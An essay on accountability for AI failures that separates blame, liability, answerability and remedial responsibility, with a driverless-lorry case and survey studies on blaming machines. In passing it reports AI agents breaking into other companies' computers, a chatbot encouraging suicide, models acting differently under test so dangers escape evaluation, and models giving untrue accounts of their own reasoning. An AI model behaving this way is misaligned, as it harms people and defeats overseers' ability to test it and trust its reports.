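# Blame and Accountability for AI Failures: Desert, Liability, Answerability and Remedial Responsibility

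## What happens after an AI system causes harm

Accountability for AI failures concerns what people owe one another after an artificial intelligence (AI) system does damage. When an automated car kills a pedestrian, a lender's software rejects a good applicant, a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into another company's computers, people ask who is to blame, who must pay, who must explain and who must put the matter right. They put these questions to the people and companies behind the system, because putting them to the system itself would achieve little. AI is not a legal person in English law, so nobody can sue it (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). Most philosophers also deny that it is a moral agent, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

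An invented example, the careful-lorry case, helps to separate the questions. A driverless lorry carrying freight between two depots at night hits and kills a pedestrian. Investigators look for carelessness and find none. The company that built the driving software tested it as thoroughly as good practice required, the haulage firm maintained the brakes and cameras, the regulator did its checks properly, and the pedestrian did nothing foolish. The case is realistic, since driverless lorries already share public roads in Texas, some with no backup driver (Mogg, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, 2026). In real crashes somebody has often been careless, but leaving carelessness out makes it easier to see which of the family's demands depend on it.

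The family may want someone to condemn. They may want money for the funeral and the household's lost income. They may also want to know how the death happened, and they may want a change to the lorry, or to how the firm runs it, so that nobody else dies the same way.

Medicine offers some evidence on how common each of these wants is. In *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 10,000 people in Great Britain, of whom 988 said that the National Health Service (NHS) had harmed them in the previous three years, either through its care or because they could not get care. Of those 988, 44.4% wanted treatment or care to redress the harm and 34.8% wanted an explanation, while only 2.1% made a claim for financial compensation. These figures do not carry over directly to a road death. The respondents were alive, many still needed treatment,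 and the NHS provides it free, so money probably mattered less to them than it would to a bereaved household. Some may also have wanted money and never claimed it. Still, most of those who wanted an explanation made no claim, which suggests that people can want an explanation without wanting money. Crocker and colleagues also note that harmed patients may complain or sue in the hope of an explanation, an apology or protection for others, so even a lawsuit may not be mainly about money. *The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals*, a systematic review, likewise found that patients and relatives wanted to hear that the institution had learnt from the error and changed.

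Different parties can meet these wants. Under the British rules for automated vehicles, insurers pay injured road users first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act*. The explanation would come from inspectors. Part 3 of the Act, *Policing and investigation* (2024), gives them the job of understanding and reducing the risks of these vehicles, and expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from their purpose. The published text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks this section as not yet in force, and Shoosmiths, in *Beyond the green light*, describes a government consultation on how to set up the inspection service, modelled on the air, rail and marine accident branches. A regulator could order changes or suspend the operator's licence. Condemnation is a matter for the criminal courts, which would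 probably find nobody to convict in the careful-lorry case, though the family could still receive money, an explanation and a safer lorry.

### The chain of people behind the system

Even a single lorry depends on a long chain of people and organisations. The table shows the usual positions in that chain and the part each would play in the careful-lorry case. One company may hold several positions, and a real chain may include several integrators or a separate firm that hosts the software.

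| Party | Part in the careful-lorry case | What it typically controls | What it typically does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sells road recordings with the pedestrians marked | Which scenes go in, and how accurate the markings are | What systems its customers will build |
| Developer | Builds and trains the driving software | The design, the training and the tests before release | The exact conditions in which others will run it |
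| Integrator | Fits the software, sensors and brakes into a lorry | How the parts work together | Weaknesses that the developer has not disclosed |
| Deployer | Runs the lorry as a haulage business | Routes, hours, maintenance, and whether to use the lorry at all | Limits that came to light further up the chain |
| User | Books the load and sends the lorry out | The instruction for one trip | How the lorry will carry it out |
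| Overseer | Watches several lorries from a control room | Whether to step in, if there is time | What the software is about to do |
| Regulator | Authorises the lorry for public roads | The conditions of entry, and the power to withdraw permission | Much of what the companies do not report |

The two right-hand columns match poorly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain with slightly different labels. Its "deployer" is the integrator here, and its business "user" is the deployer. According to the paper, developers know the limits and known failure modes of their models but not how others will use them. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model for the setting in which harm occurs. The business that finally runs the system understands that setting best but may not know about faults identified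 earlier. No single party has all the relevant knowledge, which matters because, on one view the paper cites from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, accountability only makes sense where the same party has both the knowledge and the control at the same time.

A common response is to add a human overseer. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, says the overseer would need decisions they can understand, familiarity with how the particular system works, a grasp of the moral and legal considerations, and enough time for a proper review. The person in the lorry's control room may have two or three seconds. Porter and colleagues consider it unfeasible to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten, so an overseer in that position has very little power to perform their formal duty.

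### Why these failures are hard to assign

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because nobody wrote the behaviour that failed. In a conventional program, a programmer writes a rule, such as "brake if an object is closer than this", and after an accident an investigator can find the rule and ask who wrote it. Driving software relies heavily on machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numerical settings until its outputs match a very large number of examples well enough. Engineers choose the examples, the goal and the procedure, but they do not write down how to tell a pedestrian from a shadow, and the finished settings may contain no rule that a person could read.

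Lawyers have made this feature central to their definition of AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harms from AI. Its draft defined AI as "technology that is autonomous", according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The final version also treats autonomy as the key characteristic. Whittaker explains that the term covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control over the result. AI agents take this further than a lorry does, because the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means. Reed and colleagues therefore warn that an agent's actions can surprise even the person who instructed it.

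Testing helps, but it covers only a sample of the situations that the system will meet. A developer can know before release that its driving software will fail to detect some pedestrian, but have no way of knowing which one. When people argue about whether the developer "should have known", often one side means that a death was foreseeable and the other means that this particular death was not. Testing has also become less reliable for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

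The length of the chain adds a difficulty older than AI, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to attribute moral responsibility for it to any of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum counted this among four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) summarises the other three as the habits of treating software bugs as unavoidable and of blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* traces the problem of many hands to the division of labour. No one can understand every line of a program with millions of them, so engineers work on pieces, and errors can enter when someone puts the pieces together.

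When several firms build an AI system, each may also take responsibility only for the component it directly controls and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain, a pattern that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) links to modular design. In hiring software, data vendors, model developers, platforms and employers all shape the result, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points to a mismatch between the party with the legal duty and the party with technical control. In a chatbot, several firms can each add hidden standing instructions to the same language model, often without seeing one another's. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that if the model then starts to treat some group of people worse, a firm cannot tell whether the cause was its own instructions, another firm's or the combination.

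Investigators can trace failures in bridges and aircraft, which also involve many people, partly because an engineer can compare a broken bolt with its drawing and say whether the bolt was faulty. A learned component comes with test scores but no drawing of its behaviour, so it is much less clear what would count as the faulty part. The lorry's software might have met every target the developer set, and its cameras every specification, and the failure might have come from the way the two interacted in the dark. Reed and colleagues list this kind of interaction among the reasons a deployer may be unaware of a risk. They also list suppliers keeping what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and suppliers not realising that they have created a risk.

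The family starts with almost no evidence. The haulage firm has the trip records, and the developer has the software and the test results. Some of what an investigator would want may never have existed, for example because the system did not log key inputs, a gap that Bristows raises in *Can AI be sued?*. Investigators can't rely on asking the system instead. A language model will produce a plausible account of its own reasoning on request, but Reed and colleagues caution that the account has no necessary connection with the truth. The law can make some of the missing evidence available. Shoosmiths describes a duty on organisations under the British vehicle rules to disclose safety data, with sanctions for withholding or falsifying it. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman expects questions of evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.

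The Taskforce's statement, quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), called English law a "well-developed flexible common law system" and concluded, fairly confidently, that its existing principles can deal with harm from AI. For instance, where a claimant cannot prove that the damage would have been avoided but for one party's conduct, a court may ask whether that party materially contributed to it. The Taskforce's conclusion is the considered view of leading technology barristers, but very few cases have reached the courts, so judges have had little chance to test it. It also covers only compensation. Whittaker describes negligence as the main route to liability where there is no contract, but negligence requires that someone fell short of the proper standard of care. In the careful-lorry case nobody did, and perfect records would only confirm that.

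### What "responsible" can mean

Some of the confusion after an accident arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson reproduces and in which the word describes a different relation nearly every time. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors judged him sane and so responsible for his actions, the courts held him legally responsible, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths.

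Four of these relations matter most here, and their definitions largely follow Porter and colleagues, who adapted Hart's list to AI. Causal responsibility means having helped cause the harm. Role responsibility means having tasks or duties that come with a position. Legal responsibility means being open to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. Moral responsibility means being related to the harm in a way that makes it fair for others to ask for one's reasons for acting, and to respond with praise or blame depending on those reasons.

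The four kinds of responsibility fall differently in the careful-lorry case. Many things are causally responsible, because Porter and colleagues count as a cause anything that was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. These include the developer's training choices, the haulage firm's timetable and the darkness. Many people also had role responsibility, and all of them did what their roles required. Legal responsibility depends on how local law treats harm without fault. Nobody seems to be morally to blame, at least if blame requires control and knowledge that nobody had. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a "responsibility gap".

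Confusing one sense of responsibility with another can do damage. UNESCO has recommended that ethical responsibility and liability for AI-based decisions should always be attributable to people according to their role in the system's life cycle. Porter and colleagues call this misguided, because harm can follow even when people perform their roles faultlessly. The same confusion can make a scapegoat of the person nearest to the accident, often the overseer, whose causal connection is the easiest to see. It can also benefit a company, when people take a true statement that no one is to blame to mean that no one owes the family anything.

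The family's four wants call for narrower terms than "responsible":

- Desert-based blame is blame, or punishment, that is fitting because a person deserves it for a wrong they are culpable for, whatever good it does.
- Liability is a duty, usually legal, to bear a cost such as compensation because of a harm; where it does not depend on showing fault, lawyers call it strict liability.
- Answerability is the position of someone whom others may properly ask to explain and justify their part in a harm, because those others have a right to an answer.
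- Remedial responsibility is a duty to put a bad situation right, and it may fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

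## What it means to deserve blame

People deserve many things besides blame. A student can deserve a high grade for excellent work, and diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food can deserve compensation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed desert as a relation between a person, the response they deserve, and the basis on which they deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* calls this basis a "desert base". When a driver kills someone while texting, the deserved response is blame, and the desert base is what she did and her state of mind at the time.

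Some facts about a person cannot be a desert base, that is, a reason he deserves something. If jailing an innocent engineer would calm the public after a crash, that fact about him still wouldn't make him deserve jail. Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on rules. A will may entitle a cruel, rich grandson to his grandfather's whole estate, even though a kind, poor grandson deserves a share. Liability is closer to entitlement, since a legislature can create a duty to pay whether or not anyone deserves to pay.

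The important notion in debates about responsibility is basic desert, a term associated with the philosopher Derk Pereboom. On his definition, quoted in Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), someone deserves blame "just because she has performed the action", provided she understood its moral status. This excludes justifying blame on the grounds that it would have good effects or that people would reasonably agree to a practice of blaming in such cases.

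Basic desert is a reason to blame, but other reasons can outweigh it. A widow may decide that confronting the driver would only worsen her grief, and she does nothing wrong by staying silent. McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, argues that a duty to blame would demand too much of people, especially those who have been wronged. He also assumes that blame expressed to someone's face normally harms them, which is why it needs a justification.

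### The conditions of culpability

Desert-based blame requires more than causal responsibility. A driver who reads a text message at 40 miles an hour, drifts onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian is causally responsible for the death. So is a driver who kills a pedestrian because his brakes fail without warning while he is driving normally.

| Condition | What it requires | The texting driver | The driver whose brakes fail |
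|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The ability to weigh reasons and act on them | Met: she is a competent adult | Met: so is he |
| A wrong | An act that the person ought not to have done | Met: she looked away from the road for a message that could wait | Not met: he was driving as he should |
| Control | The person could have acted otherwise in the relevant way | Met: she could have left the phone in her bag | Not met: he could not stop the car |
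| Knowledge | The person knew, or should have known, what they were doing | Met: drivers know that texting is dangerous | Not met: the brakes had just passed an inspection |
| Bad will or culpable carelessness | The act reflects malice, or too little regard for others | Met: she put a message ahead of other people's safety | Not met: he took proper care |

The first driver deserves blame and the second does not, though he may feel terrible for years. Most people would reach those verdicts without a table, but the conditions become useful when the facts are less clear-cut.

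Small children and some people with severe mental disorders are not moral agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), philosophers disagree about whether a corporation can deserve punishment, which would require it to be responsible for wrongdoing and able to understand a penalty as condemnation. A company that can't understand a fine as condemnation might still pay it, but the fine would work more like a cost of doing business.

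Someone can also do wrong without being culpable. The same entry describes a person who takes somebody else's computer. She has an excuse if she honestly and reasonably believed it was hers, or if a villain had threatened to break her child's legs unless she took it. On one account in the entry, culpability is a failure to engage properly with the reasons for and against an act. A person who makes a reasonable mistake has not failed in that way.

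A person may lack control at the time of the harm but have had it earlier. Suppose the second driver had skipped two brake services to save money. He could not stop the car when the pedestrian stepped out, but he could have booked the services, so he deserves some blame. Philosophers "trace" his responsibility back to that earlier choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility, as opposed to the direct responsibility of someone who meets every condition at the time.

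The knowledge requirement is the hardest to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy: what they are doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences and the alternatives. The texting driver knew that she was reading, that it was dangerous and that she could wait. She did not know that she would kill this pedestrian, or perhaps anyone. Some philosophers think she is blameworthy for the death only if she foresaw the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough that she could have foreseen somebody getting hurt.

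A driver who reads messages at the wheel out of habit may not be thinking about the danger at all. Some philosophers hold that only conscious beliefs count when assigning blame, so she might have an excuse. Others reply that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking about what they do. That seems a serious problem for the conscious-belief view, since not thinking about the danger is a large part of what is wrong with texting while driving.

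Ignorance can itself be a fault. Suppose the second driver skipped the services because he did not know that they mattered, and he did not know because he had thrown away the car's manual unread. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that such a driver is culpable for his ignorance only if he knew that throwing the manual away was wrong. If he did not know that either, his culpability depends on some earlier act. It must eventually trace back to an act he knew was wrong, and in ordinary life there often isn't one. Zimmerman therefore concludes that people deserve blame much less often than they suppose. Most ordinary judgements, and most legal ones, rely instead on a standard of what a person should have known. Anyone who wants to blame a company for failing to discover a danger in its product needs something like that standard.

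The last condition comes in degrees. The most serious is intending harm, as when a driver aims at the pedestrian. Next is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and then negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The texting driver is reckless if she was aware of the danger and negligent if she wasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's original 2014 entry on retributive justice notes that a punitive response becomes harder to justify at each step down, and harder still where there is no fault at all. Philosophers of criminal law disagree about whether negligence is enough for punishment. Larry Alexander, Kimberly Ferzan and Stephen Morse argue that it is not, while Andrew Simester defends punishing it.

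### Proportion and retribution

A person who deserves blame deserves only a certain amount of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, that amount depends mainly on the harm the person caused or risked and on how culpable they were. The texting driver therefore deserves less than a driver who kills on purpose. The entry cites evidence that people of very different backgrounds rank cases of violence, theft and deception with surprising consistency, even when the differences between cases are small. But agreement on a ranking doesn't settle whether the texting driver should go to prison for two years or ten, and setting actual amounts remains one of the main difficulties for any theory of deserved punishment.

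People also disagree about whether the result should affect blame. Suppose another driver reads a message while driving at the same speed on the same road but hits nobody. In the encyclopedia entry *Retributivism*, the legal philosopher Michael S. Moore explains that the Anglo-American penal system has mostly counted both the wrong done and the culpability behind it, so the driver who kills is more blameworthy. Moore also describes a rival view in which only culpability counts, so the two drivers are equally to blame.

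Proportionality also limits how severe a punishment may be. If thirty-year sentences would stop everyone from texting while driving, someone who cared only about deterrence would have a reason to impose them. A retributivist would object that no texting driver deserves thirty years.

Retributivists such as Moore hold that desert is a reason to punish as well as a limit on punishment. Moore thinks giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve is good in itself, and that crime prevention and comfort for the victims are welcome side effects. If the dead pedestrian's whole family forgave the texting driver, Moore would still see a reason to punish her. He accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one, especially where the wrong is minor or the drawbacks of punishing are serious.

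Retributivists support this with cases in which punishment does no further good. Kant imagined an island society that is about to break up with one murderer still in its prison, so that nobody will be left to deter or protect. Many people still feel that the murderer should not go free, and Moore thinks that only retributivism explains this feeling. Nietzsche thought that such feelings come from resentment, envy and cruelty. Moore replies that if he had done something terrible, he hopes he would feel guilty "unto death" and welcome punishment, and he thinks it condescending to deny that others deserve the same. But people can owe themselves harsh treatment that others have no right to impose, and it isn't obvious why someone who feels guilty should also be imprisoned.

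Many philosophers are repelled by the idea that suffering can be good. H. L. A. Hart called it "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy", in which two evils combine to make a good. Some retributivists drop this claim. They say that a wrongdoer deserves a fitting response from others, which may involve a burden, but they don't hold that the burden is good in itself. Feinberg's account also allows a milder position, because he thought that people most fundamentally deserve attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and deserve particular treatment only as a fitting way to express those attitudes. On this view, a person could deserve condemnation while whether to imprison them remained an open question. A strong public wish to punish also doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. When people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it, the mismatch is called a retribution gap.

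### Blame that does not rest on desert

Suppose the texting driver has sincerely repented and will never drive again, and blaming her would influence nobody else. If desert is basic, she still deserves blame. Other accounts of blame imply different conclusions about her.

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson drew attention to "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which people have in response to the good or ill will that others show. Resenting the driver treats her as someone from whom others may expect consideration, whereas an "objective" attitude would treat her as a hazard to manage. Philosophers disagree about how much desert these attitudes involve. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of these practices as partly consequentialist, meaning that their effects help to justify them. Erin Kelly, in *The Retributive Sentiments* (2020), reads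 him as a retributivist because he links the moral attitudes to a disposition to inflict harm on wrongdoers. Many later followers of Strawson have kept the attitudes but rejected the link to punishment.

*Personal relationships and blame* summarises T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is blameworthy if it shows something about a person's attitudes to others that damages the relations others can have with that person. To blame someone is to judge that this has happened and to change one's own relationship with them accordingly. A friend of the texting driver might stop trusting her with the children. This leaves the driver worse off, but the friend need not think that is good. Scanlon uses the word "desert" for his view and keeps the idea of a fitting response, but he rejects the retributive idea that it is good for wrongdoers to suffer. Repentance matters on this account because it can repair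 the relationship.

Forward-looking accounts justify blame by what it achieves. Manuel Vargas argues that being blamed, and seeing others blamed, makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. Pereboom rejects basic desert but keeps a kind of blame that works as moral protest and aims to protect people, repair relationships and help the wrongdoer improve. On either view, we would have little reason to blame the repentant driver if doing so would influence nobody.

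Critics say that forward-looking accounts reduce blame to a system of incentives. Vargas's version is less open to this objection than older ones because it aims to help people understand why an act was wrong, as well as to deter them from it. A second worry is that these accounts might justify blaming an innocent person when doing so would have very good effects. Hart answered this worry about punishment by separating the question of why we should have the institution from the question of who may be punished. The good that punishment does may justify having the institution, while fairness limits punishment to the guilty. A forward-looking account of blame can adopt the same limit, but it must then explain why fairness should sometimes outweigh good effects.

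These accounts mostly concern when blame is fitting. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* notes that some philosophers, including David Shoemaker, also distinguish answerability from being open to blame.

### Whether anyone deserves blame at all

Some philosophers think that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, including the texting driver. They argue that she read the message because of her habits, her impatience and the state of her brain, which came from genes, upbringing and circumstances she did not choose. If earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything she did, her act followed from events before she was born. If they did not fully determine her act, it was partly a matter of chance, which gives her no more control. Pereboom, who calls his version hard incompatibilism, concludes that she lacks the control required for basic desert in either case.

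A leading reply is that the argument requires the wrong kind of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, among others, hold that a person is responsible if they can recognise reasons and act on them. The texting driver could do both. Had she seen a police car behind her, she would probably have put the phone down. The driver with failed brakes could recognise every reason to stop but could not stop, and the reply explains this difference well. Sceptics answer that how well the texting driver responds to reasons is also a matter of luck, and the dispute has continued for decades.

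Strawson also replied that people normally excuse someone because of a particular fact, such as that she did not know what she was doing or was pushed. Determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix later ones, does not imply that everyone is always ignorant or pushed. On Pamela Hieronymi's reading in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Strawson's central argument is that no general thesis like determinism could give people a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes. Sceptics can still support restraining dangerous people, and Vicens (2022) argues in *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* that they can even accept that wrongdoers deserve protest.

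The case against blaming people for AI failures does not depend on this scepticism. If the sceptics are right, nobody deserves blame for an AI failure or for texting while driving, so AI raises no special difficulty. Gogoshin takes up many of the sceptics' criticisms of blame but sets aside their theory of free will. One can argue more narrowly by granting that the texting driver fully deserves blame, then asking whether the people who built, sold and ran an AI system had the control and knowledge that she had.

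## Whether anyone deserves blame when an AI system fails

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the people behind a machine that learns may have too little control over it, and know too little about what it will do, to be responsible for the harm it causes. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes one of his examples, a system that learns to find lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but have taken much less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Someone could blame the designers for choosing to guard more against one mistake than the other. But if that choice was reasonable, it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame for a particular false alarm.

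Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* quotes his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whether to try the machine, its programmers or the officer who sent it, and found serious difficulties with each. He called for a ban on such weapons, partly because he believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for decisions to kill.

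In 2016 John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, extended the argument to ordinary robots such as self-driving cars. He did not object to the robots. He also thought that the law could find someone to pay for the harm they do, through strict liability or public insurance funds. His concern was punishment, and his argument has six steps:

1. When something causes serious harm, people look to punish it, or someone responsible for it, because they think the target deserves it. Many moral and legal philosophers think this is the right response.
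2. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore look to punish robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. Neither the robots nor the people behind them will be proper targets for such punishment.
5. If people look for a proper target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

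Danaher claims that as robots act more independently, it will become harder to find a person who deserves punishment for what a robot does. He does not claim that there will never be such a person. He accepts that a strict retributivist could see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The problem, in his view, is that the public strongly wants someone punished, and nothing can properly satisfy that wish.

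The prediction that robots will cause more harm needs little defence. Danaher mentions a robot that killed a worker at a German car plant in 2015. Automated cars may crash less often than human drivers, which would reduce total deaths, but machines would still cause some of the remaining deaths. The rest of the argument depends on how people react to such deaths and on who, if anyone, deserves punishment for them.

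### Whether people look for someone to punish

Danaher's evidence that people want to punish comes mostly from research on human offenders. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people will give up their own money to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. They tend to base the severity of a punishment on what the offender deserves, even if they say they care more about deterrence. Psychologists have since directly studied whether people react the same way to machines.

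Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 US residents to read about a harmful act in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human, who acted alone or had a human supervisor. Participants then rated how much punishment the program, robot or human should receive, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.42 for programs and robots and 2.41 for humans. Yet participants rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54. A replication with a representative sample of 244 people produced similar results.

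Most of these participants did not expect the punishment to work. On average, they denied that it would achieve retribution or deter the machine, though they did think a machine could learn from its mistakes. People who expected punishment to satisfy retribution or to deter wanted more of it, while people who thought a machine could reform wanted no more than anyone else. These correlations are evidence against the reading that by "punish" participants meant something closer to "repair". Many participants therefore do seem to have wanted real punishment for something that, in their own view, barely knew what it was doing, though a sizeable number wanted none.

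Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared blame for robots, companies and people. Their 513 participants read about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the versions, a dry season followed and many people fell ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill, and they blamed a robot that knowingly polluted the water less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may lead people to look for the human who is really responsible. They offer this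 only as a hypothesis, but it is roughly what Danaher would predict.

People are also willing to blame several parties at once. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, reports three studies with 1,153 participants. In one, an AI system rejected a job applicant, and in the others it gave a hospital patient low priority. Participants put a good deal of blame on both the developer and the organisation using the system. Blame rose most for the developer when the system gave a discriminatory reason, such as the applicant being a woman, and most for the hospital when the patient died. Blame for the system itself depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine, and those who did blame it still blamed the developer. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by the same researchers, reports two earlier experiments on bail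 decisions, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree and expected both to justify their decisions.

People seem to blame a machine less when a human shares control of it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine et al., 2018) reports three studies, with 786, 382 and 586 participants, about cars that kill a pedestrian. When only one of two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants in the first two studies blamed the machine less than the human. In the second study, blame for the machine averaged 75.6 points when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, although it made the same mistake in both cases. These ratings combined the car with the company that made it, so the manufacturer was blamed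 less too. The effect disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Participants in a Delft University of Technology study also gave the driver of an automated vehicle most of the blame for a crash, even when the driver could not reasonably have prevented it, according to ioplus' *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*.

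Most of this evidence comes from surveys about short invented stories, where recommending punishment has no real consequences. But some people have acted on such feelings. Lima and colleagues mention attacks on automated vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. It seems safe to conclude that many people will look for someone to blame. It is less clear whether they would keep looking after learning that everyone had been careful. The importance of knowledge in the fertiliser study suggests some would stop, while the Delft result suggests others would not.

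People who blame an AI system may not all want retribution. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose treating such blame as information about what went wrong. On their account, "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, and complaints that the system overruled someone point to a loss of human control. Others condemn the outcome as unethical, which suggests that the system broke a norm they care about. The article is an opinion piece and does not test this proposal. But if they are even partly right, an explanation or a chance to appeal would satisfy some of the people whom Danaher expects to demand punishment.

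### Whether the machine could deserve punishment

Danaher doubts that robots can have the states of mind that culpability requires. A program can pursue a goal effectively without anything that works like a belief or an intention. Even a program with beliefs might be unable to recognise moral reasons.

This argument was easier to accept in 2016, when few machines could describe a plan in words. Killoran and Park reply that current systems can imitate intentional action through reasoning and planning but still lack moral understanding. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), adds that holding something responsible is pointless unless others' reactions can affect it, mentally or physically. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day meet this condition. It includes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one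 with microchips that do the same work, which raises the question of whether it would still be absurd to say that a machine could feel pain.

Cogley argues that a military robot could be blameworthy within its own area of work, even if it felt nothing, provided it had an internal state he calls "machine guilt". This state would register that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would then change what the robot does in future. A robot that works among people will need some way of learning from criticism, because it will make mistakes. The argument gives a fairly good reason to criticise such a robot, since criticism would improve it, but a weaker reason to think that it deserves to suffer a penalty. Cogley accepts that whether to punish it depends on why punishing humans is reasonable. He also says that such robots are a long way off.

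Punishing a machine would also raise practical problems. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, discusses deletion as an equivalent of the death penalty. But an AI system may run in many places and exist in several versions, so a court would have to decide which of them was the accused. In the careful-lorry case, the simplest view is that the driving software is a dangerous product with a fault nobody knew about. The haulage firm should stop using it, but nothing suggests that the software deserves blame or punishment.

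### Engineers, operators and the choices they made earlier

Programmers of a learning system may neither intend what it does nor be reckless about it, because it learns behaviour they did not expect. Danaher thinks they will therefore often deserve no blame. Where they deserve some, he expects it to be weak, because large teams build these systems and no member controls the result. An engineer who labelled a few hundred images carelessly might deserve a reprimand, but hardly a punishment proportionate to a death. On Da Silva's definition, a responsibility gap can exist even when several people are partly responsible, if their combined responsibility is much less than the harm seems to call for.

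Operators can be in a similar position. The handbook chapter compares a soldier who kills a suspect with a pistol to one who uses a semi-autonomous drone. The drone searches for the suspect and reports that it has found him. The soldier checks the report and gives the order to fire, but a manufacturing defect has led the drone to the wrong man. The soldier still bears some responsibility, but most people would think him less responsible than if he had picked out the wrong man himself.

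It is easy to confuse cases like the careful lorry, where nobody deserves blame, with cases where somebody does but nobody can find out who. The chapter gives the example of stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. Many AI failures will probably be like the chewing gum case, and better records would help identify who is to blame for them.

The chapter also disputes the idea of control behind the argument. On its reading, Matthias and Sparrow think that control requires being able to influence events after setting them in motion. For example, a driver with epilepsy may know that he could have a seizure, drive anyway, lose control of the car and seriously injure a cyclist. He could do nothing at the moment of the crash, yet few people would excuse him, because his responsibility traces back to his choice to drive despite the known danger. The chapter argues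 that people who decide to use an autonomous car or weapon likewise accept responsibility for the risk, because they know what kinds of accident can happen, even if they cannot know when or where.

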